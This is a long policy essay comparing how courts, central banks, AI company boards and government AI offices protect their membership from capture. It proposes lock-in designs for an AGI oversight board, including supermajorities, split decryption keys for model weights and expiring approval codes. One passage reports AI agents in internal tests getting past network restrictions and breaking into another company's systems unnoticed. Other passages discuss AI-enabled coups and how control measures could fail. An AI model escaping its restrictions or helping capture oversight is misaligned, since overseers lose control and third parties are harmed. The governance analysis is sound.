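Few politicians expected the lock to work. Bavin himself said parliament couldn't bind its successors, and Lang called the bill "so much waste paper". Lang won 55 of the 90 lower-house seats in 1930 and got two bills through both houses, one to repeal section 7A and one to abolish the Council. His opponents let the bills pass so that the courts could decide whether the lock was binding. Arthur Trethowan, a Council member, sued to stop the bills from reaching the governor. He won 4–1 in the state's Supreme Court, 3–2 in Australia's High Court, and finally in the Privy Council, the British court that heard appeals from Australia.

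The judges relied on a British act of 1865 that let colonial legislatures change their own constitution, powers and procedure, as long as they followed whatever "manner and form" the law in force required. Section 7A was in force, so Lang needed a referendum even to repeal it.

This reasoning doesn't transfer easily to other bodies. It depended on a higher law that the state couldn't change, and that law covered only the legislature, so it wouldn't have protected an ordinary commission. Section 7A also left the governor free to appoint more members, so a government could still have packed the Council to get its other bills through, though it would have needed the voters' approval to abolish it.

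Wording can decide such cases. A 1947 law in Western Australia required an absolute majority (more than half of all members) in each house for any bill to "amend" the state's electoral distribution. The government tried to repeal the law instead and argued that a repeal wasn't an amendment. The High Court rejected that argument in 2003. Its ruling ended 25 years in which, according to Johnston (2017) in *Attorney General (WA) v Marquet*, such clauses had hardly restrained the state's parliament. Section 7A had avoided this problem by naming both repeal and amendment.

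The main objection to section 7A is that Bavin passed it without the referendum it requires for repeal. Loveland suggests he probably avoided a referendum because he would have lost. Loveland also thinks the Privy Council would have upheld a two-thirds requirement enacted by a bare majority. That would let a temporary majority protect its own arrangements from a larger majority later. It would be fairer to require a lock to pass by the same kind of vote needed to repeal it.

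### What Germany left out

Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, used to say only that each house of parliament elects half of the Constitutional Court's judges. An ordinary law set their number, terms and retirement age. Karpenstein told a parliamentary committee that lawyers had warned since the 1960s that this gave the legislature dangerous influence over the Court. The Court has two eight-judge panels, called senates. In 2019 the journalist Maximilian Steinbeis imagined a new chancellor who used a simple majority to add a third and sent it every case against the government.

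After what had happened in Poland and elsewhere, Germany's main parties agreed to protect the Federal Constitutional Court's composition rules. The Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Grundgesetzes (Artikel 93 und 94)* (2024) wrote into the Basic Law the two senates of eight, the twelve-year terms, the retirement age of 68 and the ban on re-election. Hamenstädt's *Strengthening the Resilience of the German Federal Constitutional Court* reports that 600 of the 733 members of the Bundestag, the lower house, voted for it on December 19, 2024. The Bundesrat, which represents the state governments, approved it the next day. After the election of February 2025, the sponsoring parties still in the Bundestag held 413 of its 630 seats, seven short of the two-thirds needed to amend the Basic Law.

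But the amendment left out the rule that judges are elected by a two-thirds vote, which is still in ordinary law. An earlier draft by federal and state officials, the Niedersächsisches Justizministerium's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Grundgesetzes*, would have included it and required the Bundesrat's consent to any change in the Court's statute. The Bundestag (2026) said in answer to a citizen's petition that the parties had discussed locking in the two-thirds vote, but that the idea lacked enough support.

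Putting the two-thirds rule for electing judges in the Basic Law would let a party with just over a third of the seats block every new judge, and the other parties couldn't lower the threshold without its votes. Leaving the rule in ordinary law lets a simple majority lower the threshold and then choose judges alone. Schneider (2024) reports in *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Grundgesetzes* that the Constitutional Court took no position because the arguments depended partly on forecasts of future majorities.

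Parliament dealt with deadlock by providing that if one house hasn't elected a judge within three months of receiving the Court's own nominations, the other house may fill the seat. The other house also needs a two-thirds vote, so a majority has no reason to wait, unlike under Poland's fallback.

The two-thirds rule is still the weak point because ordinary law sets it. A party that controlled only the Bundestag could lower the threshold and, as terms ended, choose four of the eight judges in each senate. Those four could protect its laws, since a senate that splits four to four can't declare a law unconstitutional. The party might even get more than half the judges by keeping the two-thirds rule for the Bundesrat alone and filling the Bundesrat's seats on the Court whenever it missed the deadline, which ordinary law also sets. The Court might reject such a scheme as an abuse, but the new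 text doesn't clearly forbid it.

So far the problem has been reaching a two-thirds majority at all. In July 2025 the Bundestag failed to elect Frauke Brosius-Gersdorf, a law professor. Behnke, in *Der Krug geht so lange zum Brunnen, bis er bricht*, blames the decline of the informal norms that hold coalitions together. In October 2026 the government nonetheless saw no need to change the election rules, according to the Bundestag's *Keine Änderung bei Verfassungsrichterwahl geplant* (2026).

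### India's unamendable principle

In India, even a constitutional amendment with almost unanimous support failed to change who selects judges. Since 1993 the collegium, a group of the most senior judges, has effectively chosen new higher-court judges. In 2014 both houses of parliament voted to replace it with a six-member commission, and more than half of the states ratified the amendment. The commission would have had three senior judges, the law minister and two "eminent persons" chosen by the prime minister, the chief justice and the leader of the opposition. Any two members could have blocked a candidate, so the three judges could no longer have appointed anyone by themselves.

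The Supreme Court struck the amendment down in October 2015 by four votes to one. It relied on its 1973 ruling that parliament can't use amendments to destroy the constitution's "basic structure", which includes judicial independence. The majority held that this independence required judges to have the decisive say in appointments.

The ruling's weakness is that the constitution doesn't mention the collegium. It tells the president to consult judges, and the Court had turned consultation into control in 1993. The judges were therefore protecting their own power under a rule the Court had created. Even one of the four judges in the majority criticized the collegium's lack of transparency.

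India's Parliament can enlarge the Supreme Court by ordinary law, but this is a poor way to pack it because a collegium of senior judges chooses who fills the new seats. Governments have instead delayed appointing people the collegium recommended. This kind of lock also depends on judges willing to enforce it. Hungary's Constitutional Court has refused to review the content of constitutional amendments, and a packed court would have even less reason to review it.

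### A treaty for a central bank

The European Central Bank's Governing Council, which sets interest rates for the euro area, consists of a six-member Executive Board and the heads of 21 national central banks. EU treaties fix this composition and limit each board member to a single eight-year term. Changing these rules requires all 27 EU countries to agree and then ratify the change under their own constitutions, so no parliament or national government can add a seat alone.

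Nobody has made a serious attempt to pack the Council, so its composition rules are untested. Its members' protection against dismissal has held at least once. In 2018 Latvia barred the head of its central bank, Ilmārs Rimšēvičs, from office during a corruption investigation. The EU's top court annulled the ban a year later because Latvia hadn't given it enough evidence.

Political pressure can remove a member even where the treaty gives no power to dismiss one. In 2011 Mario Draghi was about to become president of the European Central Bank, which would leave two Italians and nobody from France on its Executive Board. French leaders pressed the other Italian, Lorenzo Bini Smaghi, to resign, and he left about a year and a half early. National governments also influence who runs their own central banks, and the heads of those banks hold most of the seats on the Governing Council. But each government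 can fill only one seat this way, so capturing the Council would take many governments acting together.

### When a supermajority is no protection

A supermajority rule protects a body only while no single group holds the supermajority. In Hungary, Orbán's alliance could meet the two-thirds requirement alone. A higher threshold makes this less likely but increases deadlock.

Parties that want such a lock must also act while they have the votes to pass it. In the German state of Mecklenburg-Vorpommern, three parties tried to protect the state's constitutional court before the September 2026 election. They feared that the far-right AfD would win enough seats to block new judges. The Humanistische Union's *SPD, Linke und Grüne scheitern mit ihrem Versuch, das Recht zu schützen* reports that the plan won 45 votes to 26, short of the two-thirds it needed, because the AfD and the center-right CDU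 opposed it.

A lock is safer if changing it requires consent from people who don't answer to the same party leaders. Voters can provide that check, because they don't always support their party's plans for institutions. Queensland's voters refused to abolish the state's upper house in 1917, two years after electing a Labor government. Voters in New South Wales also refused to abolish theirs in 1961, and gave Labor a larger majority soon afterward. But Turkey's voters approved both of the referendums that remade its judicial council, so a popular government may still get what it wants. A treaty among 27 countries spreads consent more widely, because one election can't change all of their governments.

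### What else a lock protects

Locks preserve bad rules as well as good ones. In 1933 voters in New South Wales narrowly approved a new Council of 60 members, elected only by members of the two houses of parliament. Section 7A protected this odd arrangement, which lasted until another referendum introduced direct elections in 1978. At the European Central Bank, even a minor mistake in the treaty rules could survive because one country refused to correct it.

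A lock can protect captured members in the same way. If a party gained control of Germany's Constitutional Court by lowering the threshold for electing judges, the 2024 amendment would stop the next government from adding seats or shortening terms unless it had two-thirds of both houses. That government could restore the old threshold by simple majority, but the judges already chosen could serve out their twelve-year terms.

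## What protects the membership of today's AI oversight bodies?

Anthropic and OpenAI protect the membership of their oversight bodies better than the US federal government protects that of any of its own AI oversight bodies. Each company has given a separate body the right to choose directors, under rules that management can't change alone. The government's main AI testing office has no members to protect, and no statute establishes it. But the companies' rules are weaker than the treaty that protects the European Central Bank, and in 2023 most of OpenAI's directors left the board without any change to the rules.

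### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors may weigh a stated public mission against profit. In 2023 it amended its charter to create Class T shares and gave them all to a trust. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with backgrounds in fields such as AI safety and national security, and no financial interest in the company. The shares let the trustees elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors, a number that grew in stages. According to Anthropic, directors chosen by the trustees became a majority of the board when Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, joined.

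The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust serve one-year terms and choose their own successors, so investors can't take over the Trust by waiting for vacancies. They might try to dilute its power by enlarging the company's board. If the Trust had a right to exactly four of seven seats, adding two directors elected by other stockholders would leave its directors outvoted five to four. A right to elect a majority would give it at least five of the nine seats. Anthropic has promised the Trust a majority, which would protect it from this dilution if the charter uses the same wording.

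The bigger weakness is that a large enough supermajority of stockholders can change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) defends this as "a kind of failsafe". There is a good case for a failsafe, because nobody outside elects the trustees, and without one, five people and their chosen successors could control a very powerful company indefinitely. But this one lets the people whose financial interests the Trust is supposed to balance amend the Trust.

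*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that stockholders might be able to overrule the Trust. Whether they can depends on the voting threshold and on who holds the votes. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2026), a database with automated fact-checking, lists two routes to an amendment before November 2025, one of which required 75% of the voting power, excluding Class T shares. Holders of just over a quarter of those votes could have blocked that route, though not necessarily the other. Anthropic has said that the required supermajority rises as the Trust gains power.

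Enforcement also favors investors. The company can sue to enforce the trust agreement, and so can groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough. Stockholders have more reason to sue if the trustees neglect them than if the trustees neglect the public. If stockholders abolished the Trust, they would presumably elect the directors it now elects, as stockholders do in most Delaware companies.

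### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI started as a nonprofit and later set up a company under the nonprofit's control. In October 2025 it turned the company into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, and renamed the nonprofit the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, agreed not to object on certain conditions. Under the conditions listed by Delaware News (2025), the Foundation keeps "the sole power and authority to appoint" the Group's directors, as well as the power to remove them.

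Adding seats to the Group's board can't weaken the Foundation's control, because the Foundation fills all of them. Anthropic's Trust fills only some of the seats on Anthropic's board, so its influence depends on the total number of seats.

The Foundation's control has limits, though. Under the agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), the Foundation can appoint directors only while it holds a special class of shares, Class N, and the agreement provides for a decision to give them up. In both states' conditions, the word "sole" applies to appointing directors but not to removing them, so the wording doesn't rule out letting someone else remove a director too, although the Foundation would still choose the replacement.

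Neowin's *OpenAI cements new corporate structure for long-term AGI mission* reports that the Foundation's directors choose their own successors and were also to sit on the Group's board. The overlap was meant to keep the two boards aligned. It also means that the Group's directors largely supervise themselves, so anyone who won over one board would have won over the other.

The *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a campaign critical of the restructuring, counts 20 concessions that OpenAI made to the attorneys general. The campaign considers the result contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but much better than the original plan. The Foundation can halt the release of a model, and the Group's directors have a duty to put the mission ahead of shareholders' interests in safety and security decisions. Not For Private Gain (2026) still regarded that duty as the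 most important concession. Unlike a rule about appointments, the duty binds whoever holds the seats, so it is useful even if the wrong people are appointed.

OpenAI can't release itself from these conditions, because it agreed to them with two elected attorneys general who don't work for its investors. Anthropic's Trust has no comparable outside protector. OpenAI's protection still depends on an attorney general being willing to act, and Queensland's upper house lost its outside protection when the British government chose not to use its veto. If the Foundation dissolved, charity law would generally require its assets to go to other charitable purposes, so the Group's investors couldn't simply take its shares.

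### How OpenAI's board lost its majority

OpenAI's nonprofit board had full legal control in November 2023 as well. It had six members, and no investor could dismiss any of them. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no board seat. On November 17, four of the six (Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley, Ilya Sutskever and Adam D'Angelo) dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and removed him from the board. They also removed Greg Brockman as chair, and he quit.

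Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the board resigned. Sutskever himself signed their letter, and investors also pressed for Altman's return. On November 21 the company announced a deal to bring Altman back as chief executive, with an initial board of D'Angelo, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers. D'Angelo was the only one of the four directors who had dismissed Altman to stay on. Altman rejoined the board the following March.

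The OpenAI directors gave up their seats as part of a settlement, as Lorenzo Bini Smaghi did under French pressure at the European Central Bank. Nobody had added a seat to OpenAI's board, changed who selected its members or cut short a term. Most of OpenAI's value lay in its staff, so directors who held on might have controlled a company with hardly anyone in it. The directors said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave few details. They might have kept more support if they had explained themselves better, so a board in their position would not necessarily lose.

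The 2025 conditions don't solve this problem, since a right to appoint directors can't stop directors from resigning. A government regulator is less exposed to it. Engineers can ruin an AI company by threatening to leave for a competitor, but the regulator's legal powers cover the competitor too.

### American offices without a statute

In late 2023, after an executive order from President Joe Biden, the Commerce Department created the US AI Safety Institute to test advanced models and write guidance. President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported at the time. He also had it focus more on American competitiveness and on national-security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

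Lutnick could do this by announcement because no statute fixed the institute's purpose and it had no board to object. The new mission wasn't necessarily worse, since those risks are among the most serious AI poses. But a later secretary could redirect the office again, or close it, just as quickly.

The House Science Committee approved a bill in June 2026 that would give CAISI a legal basis, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A statute would stop a secretary from abolishing the center, but it wouldn't necessarily protect the director. *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*, from Congresswoman Trahan's office, describes another version that would give CAISI $100 million a year and let the secretary appoint its director.

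The federal process for assessing frontier models also rests on an executive order, EO 14409 (Federation of American Scientists, *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, 2026). Any later president can revoke the order.

Advisory boards are just as easy to empty, even when their members are prominent or an investigation is unfinished. On January 20, 2025, the acting homeland security secretary ended every membership on the department's advisory committees and told members they could reapply. One of these committees was the AI Safety and Security Board, set up in 2024, whose members included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia. Another, the Cyber Safety Review Board, was investigating a Chinese intrusion into American phone networks.

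### Britain and the European Union

Britain's AI Security Institute has a similarly thin legal basis. Ministers set it up as the AI Safety Institute in 2023, inside a government department and without an act of Parliament. In February 2025 they renamed it and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Its reputation and technical staff probably protect it more than any rule does.

The European Union's AI Office is also part of a larger institution, the European Commission, but the powers it uses have a firmer legal basis. The EU's AI Act gives the Commission the power to supervise general-purpose AI models, and the Commission assigns the work to the Office. If the Commission closed the Office, it would still have those powers and would have to get someone else to use them. EU treaties govern the Commission's membership, currently one commissioner from each country, so no single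 government can pack it. These protections don't guarantee strict enforcement, because the Commission still decides who runs the Office and how many people work there.

The AI Act also provides for a scientific panel of independent experts, who can alert the Office when they think a model poses a systemic risk. The Commission selects them and, after consulting national representatives, sets their number. Its 2025 rules allow up to 60 experts with renewable two-year terms. Experts must be independent of AI companies, but those who want another term have some reason not to annoy the Commission. Packing the panel would achieve little because it can only warn and advise.

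### The regulators in three American bills

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals to regulate frontier AI that Congress had in December 2026. All three would put the regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies and let CAISI limit how fast capabilities grow. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

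An earlier FRONTIER text, which Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in July, shows how little attention composition has received. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) creates an under secretary for AI security in a single line of the definitions, which provides only that the commerce secretary appoints this official. The under secretary would write the rules for companies' safety plans and license the private organizations that assess the largest developers. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a LessWrong post, points out that the Senate confirms all the Commerce Department's other under secretaries, and that the bill has no section establishing the office and authorizes no money for it.

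Under the July text, private assessors would have to disclose their funding and show that they were independent of AI companies, and they could lose their licenses if they lost that independence. But nothing comparable would protect the under secretary from the commerce secretary. The under secretary would also choose how to form the expert panels that advise on those licenses, so an under secretary who disliked the advice could look for other experts.

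The same official could narrow the law's coverage without changing any office. The July text covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and the under secretary could raise that threshold but not lower it. The bill requires the threshold to track catastrophic risk and delays any change by at least 180 days, which would give opponents time to sue. Even so, it is odd to let an office that the secretary controls exempt companies but not bring more of them under the law.

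The commerce secretary, rather than the under secretary, would hold the strongest powers. Under the July text, the secretary would issue emergency orders to suspend a model, after consulting the under secretary. Under the SAFE AI Act, the secretary could block a release. Protecting the under secretary would therefore leave the most important decisions with a member of the president's Cabinet. Making the regulator an independent commission wouldn't fully solve this problem, since *Slaughter* lets the president dismiss such commissioners at will.

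One useful safeguard in the current bills is that none of them would override stronger state laws. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs calls the SAFE proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). If a president filled the federal regulator with people who didn't want to regulate, states could still act. The July FRONTIER text would have blocked new state laws on several of the same subjects.

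California's 2024 bill SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, would have created a Board of Frontier Models (*SB 53 APCP Analysis*, 2025). The governor would have appointed five of the nine members, subject to confirmation by the state Senate, and legislative leaders would have appointed the other four. As with the Massachusetts ethics commission, more than one official would have chosen the board's members, but the legislature could have rewritten the rules by ordinary law.

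The table shows who could make each move. Changing the voting rules matters only for the company boards, since the government offices don't decide by vote and the EU panel only advises.

| Body | Adding seats | Replacing the people | Changing the selector | Abolishing it or moving its powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Trust | Dilutes it only if it has a fixed number of board seats | Trustees, as one-year terms end | Supermajority of stockholders | Supermajority of stockholders |
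| OpenAI Foundation | Can't dilute its control of the Group | Its own directors, perhaps under pressure | Restricted by the attorneys general's conditions | Possible if it gives up its Class N shares |
| CAISI | No seats | Commerce secretary | Commerce secretary | Commerce secretary |
| UK AI Security Institute | No seats | Ministers | Ministers | Ministers |
| EU AI Office | No seats | European Commission | European Commission | Commission can close it but keeps the powers |
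| EU scientific panel | European Commission, within its rules | European Commission, as terms end | EU lawmakers | EU lawmakers |
| FRONTIER Act's under secretary (July text) | No seats | Commerce secretary | Congress | Congress |

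## How could the size and selection rules of an AGI oversight board be locked in?

The safest arrangement would require consent from people outside the governing party to change an AGI board's composition rules, and would prevent the AI systems from running without approvals that no single faction could give. Legal locks have protected some courts and central banks, but someone trying to capture an AGI board might have more to gain, move faster and be able to ignore judges.

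### Why AGI is a harder case

Control of an AGI project could be worth more than control of any court. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a note from a research group that studies advanced AI, argues that if AI progress speeds up enough, the first project to build AGI could become a world government without anyone planning it. The project's board would by default make the final decisions about how the systems behave, and the systems could give the project an overwhelming military and economic lead. Forethought calls this speculative, and slower progress would let rivals catch up. But even a small chance of such power makes packing the board more attractive. Politicians hesitate to pack courts partly because their opponents could do the same after the next election, and someone who expects to control every later election has little reason to fear that.

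Decisions may also be needed within hours. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes that any technical employee of a US government project could halt a training run at once. The employee might have to give internal reviewers a written justification within the hour, and the board would hear of a credible threat a few hours later. Courts are much slower. Even Delaware's took three and a half months to rule against Ionic's directors. *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) warns that a government using AI could act too fast for courts to stop it, leaving people to seek remedies afterwards.

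A ruling also needs people to carry it out. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* notes that several South Korean commanders refused orders during the 2024 constitutional crisis, which probably prevented something worse. AI systems built to obey wouldn't refuse, and Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that a head of state could remove an important check by replacing officials with loyal AI.

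Locking in a board's size and selection rules can help protect its independence, but the board also needs information to act on. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes technical control, which is whether anyone can stop a system, from institutional control, which requires identifiable people with the information, authority, independence and time to decide to stop it. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal tests got past network restrictions and broke into parts of another company's systems. Engineers saw some of the unauthorized traffic in May but didn't understand its significance until an audit in July, so even a perfectly independent board would have had nothing to vote on before then.

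### What the published designs leave open

Forethought wants somebody to write a template for a government AI project now, because a government will probably design one during a crisis and use whatever plan already exists. Two published designs describe the board in some detail.

An act of Congress would give Hastings-Woodhouse's board its powers. The project would need a supermajority of the board to pass each checkpoint, such as starting a large training run or giving a model access to new systems. The proposal's main model is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The president appoints its five members with the Senate's consent, no more than three can belong to one party, and the National Academy of Sciences keeps a list of qualified people. If a supermajority meant four votes of five, the president's party would need at least one vote from outside the party. But the proposal predates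 *Slaughter* by nine months, and a president can now probably dismiss such members at will. A later Congress could also add seats by ordinary law.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes a draft treaty modeled on the satellite organization Intelsat. The United States would hold 52% of the shares, and eight other founding members would hold 15% between them. Another 10% would go to all countries in good standing, and the project would sell the remaining 23% in stages, partly to companies. Votes would be proportional to shares, except that companies' shares would carry no votes. Major decisions, including amendments to the treaty, would need two-thirds of the vote.

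If unsold shares don't count toward the voting total, the United States could amend the treaty alone at the start, because it would have 52 of the 77 points that carry votes, or 67.5%. The same could happen later if companies bought nearly all of the remaining shares. Forethought's summary of the plan includes a requirement that would prevent this, which is that two-thirds of the founding members (six of the nine countries) must also agree. The draft treaty text omits that requirement.

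### Twelve options

Forethought proposes a treaty and split keys for an AGI project. The other ten options adapt rules from courts, commissions and companies, so the evidence for them comes from bodies with less at stake.

| Option | Move it blocks | Main cost | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the size in a constitution or charter | Adding or removing seats | A bad size is hard to correct | Germany's Constitutional Court |
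| Name the selectors and their successors | Changing who appoints | A named office may lose its independence | Massachusetts's three appointing officers, without rules on successors |
| Require the selectors' consent to changes | Adding seats, changing selectors | One selector can refuse a good reform | Goosehead's founders, who choose directors and can veto a change in the board's size |
| Double entrenchment | Repealing the lock first | It protects mistakes too | New South Wales's section 7A |
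| Delay new seats until after an election | Adding seats | Useful reforms also wait | Israel's 2025 amendment |
| Cap the seats one government can fill | Adding seats, mass replacement | Seats may stay empty after several departures | Staggered terms at the Federal Reserve |
| Let members finish their terms in any successor body | Abolition, merger | The new body may be too large at first | The two regulators reinstated in Spain |
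| Make powers lapse on abolition | Abolition, moving powers | Useful work stops too | The National Labor Relations Board without a quorum |
| Set defaults for vacancies and quorum | Emptying seats, boycotts | Whoever fills the gap gains power | Germany's rule that one house can fill the other's late seats |
| Let members and selectors sue | Any move that breaks the rules | Lawsuits take time | Delaware's shareholders |
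| A treaty | One country changing the rules | Every member can block a correction | The European Central Bank |
| Keys held by separate selectors | Moving powers, ignoring rulings | Lost keys and deadlock | Forethought's plan to split model weights |

Fixing the board's size is little use unless the same text also fixes the members' terms, who selects them and the voting threshold. Germany left one voting threshold in ordinary law. The charter should also say who can change the computing threshold above which a project needs approval, since the July FRONTIER text would let one official raise it. A permanent figure would soon be wrong because developers keep learning to do more with less computing, so the board itself could change the figure by its usual supermajority.

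The charter should name offices, not individuals, as selectors and say who takes over if the legislature abolishes or merges one of them. The selectors should also gain office in different ways, because three officials from the same party who are elected on the same day are in effect one selector. It would be harder for a party to win over a chief justice, a scientific academy and a conference of state governors in a single election. All three could still be pressured, and an academy would attract a lot of pressure once it began choosing members of a powerful board.

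A consent rule needs double entrenchment, meaning the rule itself must be protected from repeal. Otherwise a legislature can repeal it and then add the seats. But the rule also lets a faction that already controls one selector block repairs to the board.

Delaying new selection rules works by making packers uncertain who will benefit, as Israel's coalition found when it lost the election before its rules took effect. On a nine-member board with a two-thirds rule, capping each government at three appointments per term would still let a faction with three seats reach six. The cap would have to be two, and someone outside the government would have to fill any other vacancies.

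The charter could make its rules survive the board's abolition by defining a successor as any body that does substantially the same work, as European courts do. Having the board's powers lapse when it is abolished is a stronger protection, but it is easy to draft badly. It works if the law forbids large training runs without the board's approval, because the ban stays in place after the board is gone. If the law instead allows AI training unless the board objects, abolishing the board removes the only obstacle. A legislature could repeal the ban in the same act that abolishes the board, but it would have to vote openly to make unsupervised AGI development legal. A president trying to eliminate the board through a reorganization couldn't lift the ban at all.

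Germany's three-month deadline for filling a seat would be too long for an AGI board, which might have to meet at a few hours' notice. Each selector could name a deputy in advance for every member it appoints, and the deputy would take over as soon as the seat became vacant. Any three members should be able to call a meeting, so that a chair can't block the board by refusing to convene it, as Israel's justice minister did with the committee that selects judges.

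Lawsuits over composition rules would help most if a contested change were suspended until a court ruled, as the case of Poland's Supreme Court judges suggests. Suspension does little harm, since the old board keeps working. In US federal courts, someone who sues must have a concrete injury. A member who lost a seat would have one, but a member whose vote counted for less might not.

A treaty needs a way to punish a country that leaves. The founding members in Forethought's proposal include the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany because chipmaking depends on them, and they could threaten to withhold equipment. Half of the project's data centers would also be outside the United States. This leverage may be more useful than the treaty's text, since the strongest member could otherwise leave once it had what it wanted.

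### How split keys would work

A trained AI model is a set of numbers called weights. Forethought would encrypt the weights, give each founding member a part, and allow decryption only if two-thirds of the members agreed. Cryptographers already know how to divide a key into nine shares so that any six can be used to reconstruct it and any five reveal nothing about it.

Splitting the key that unlocks the model into shares protects against packing in a way that law can't. A legislature could add nine seats to the board overnight, but the new members couldn't get working shares of the existing key unless enough of the current holders took part. Without their help, packing the board would change who votes but not who can unlock the model.

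The protection covers only the encrypted copy. While a model is running, whoever controls the computers may be able to copy it. A government could also train a new model or force holders to hand over their shares. Forethought includes the idea only "if technically feasible".

The two published designs also conflict over how to stop a model. Forethought wants kill switches that the leaders of every founding member can use. Hastings-Woodhouse wants data centers cut off from outside networks to prevent theft, which rules out a remote switch. Even the president's order would go through a designated person in the project. Expiring approvals could reconcile the two designs. The machines would stop unless they received a new code every few days, which someone could carry into the building by hand.

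Such a system would need to be tested before anyone relied on it. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a stop authority that nobody has used or tested is "a claim, not a fact", and ask for tests under independent observation. O'Keefe and colleagues raise the possibility that government AI could comply with court orders automatically. That would make rulings harder to ignore, but it would also create a much stronger reason to pack the court.

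### Testing a sample charter

Suppose an AGI board has nine members with staggered six-year terms. Three selectors choose three members each, and one of each selector's seats comes up every two years. The project needs approval from two-thirds of the members in office to train or deploy a major new model. One faction controls one selector, so it has three votes, and it wants approvals that the other six members would refuse. It also has a majority in the legislature, which can change all of these rules by ordinary law.

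| Move | What would give the faction six votes or their equivalent | Clause that blocks it |
|---|---|---|
| Adding seats | Nine new allies (12 of 18) | The selectors share new seats equally, so the faction stays at one-third |
| Removing seats | Five fewer opponents (3 of 4) | An approval always needs at least six votes |
| Lowering the retirement age | Three replacements (6 of 9) | Each selector fills its own vacancies |
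| Leaving seats empty | Five vacancies (3 of 4) | Six-vote minimum, with deputies to fill the gaps |
| Abolishing and recreating the board | One act and a new set of members | Members finish their terms, and the selectors keep their seats |
| Changing the selectors | Taking over another selector's three seats | All three selectors must consent |
| Lowering the voting threshold | A threshold of one-third (3 of 9) | The threshold has the same lock as the size |
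| Moving the powers | No seats at all | Training stays illegal without this board's approval, and the keys stay where they are |
| Winning over a second selector | Three more seats (6 of 9) | None of these clauses |

The charter needs both the six-vote minimum and the two-thirds rule. If it required only six votes, the faction could add three seats and win with six of twelve. If it required only two-thirds of the members in office, the faction could win once five seats were vacant. Requiring two-thirds of all seats, filled or not, and never fewer than six votes prevents both.

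The last row shows the main weakness. Three seats plus three seats gives the faction six of nine, exactly two-thirds. It doesn't have to change the board's size, terms or voting rule, so a court would have nothing to strike down. Requiring all three selectors to consent to changes wouldn't help either, because the faction doesn't need any changes.

Staggered terms slow this down. The faction would gain its fourth vote within two years, its fifth within four and its sixth within six. The fourth vote would already let it block approvals, because only five members would remain on the other side. If selectors could recall their members, though, the whole change could take a day. Selectors should therefore have no power of recall, even though they then couldn't quickly correct a poor choice.

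There are three ways to make a second selector insufficient.

1. Require seven votes. Two selectors' members would need one more vote, but any three members could then block an approval.
2. Keep six votes, but require at least one from each selector's members. This also stops a faction with two selectors. It gives each selector's three members a veto if they act together, but not every other group of three.
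3. Add a fourth selector and three more seats. Two-thirds of twelve is eight, so a faction would need three selectors to approve anything. Blocking would take five votes, so one selector couldn't do it alone.

The first two changes give the original faction a veto it didn't have. On a board that must approve risky steps, the faction could use this veto to stop the project but not to push it forward. It might still trade its consent for something else. The fourth selector avoids this problem and looks like the best choice, if there is a fourth institution independent of the other three.

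The rule for using keys to unlock a model should match the voting rule. If any two of three selectors could unlock a model, a faction that already had one selector and won over a second would get the keys as well as the votes.

### What US law leaves open

A federal board that could halt an AI company would have executive power, so under *Slaughter* the president could probably dismiss its members at will. The Constitution also limits who can appoint them. The president nominates senior officers and the Senate confirms them, while Congress may let the president alone, department heads or courts appoint lower-ranking ones. So an academy or a group of governors could only recommend candidates.

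Congress could still make dismissals less useful to a president. Suppose the sample board needed six votes to act and no one could train a large model without its approval. If a president dismissed six opponents, the three remaining members could not approve anything until the Senate confirmed three more allies. The law would also have to ban temporary members, because the president could appoint them without the Senate. This protection is strong only when the other party controls the Senate.

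In *Slaughter*, Justice Gorsuch and the dissenters suggested that Congress might never have given agencies such broad powers without protecting their independence. Congress could make that link explicit for an AGI board by ending the board's power to approve training if a court struck down its members' protection from removal. The ban on unapproved training would remain, so a president who wanted approvals would gain little from attacking the protection. Courts would have to decide whether to honor such a clause, and a president might argue that Congress can't make a military project wait for a board's approval at all.

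Congress's control of money is a firmer basis. Congress could fund a government AGI project for one year at a time and only for work the board had approved. The project could then continue only if Congress passed a new law each year, and a president couldn't use the veto to keep it going.

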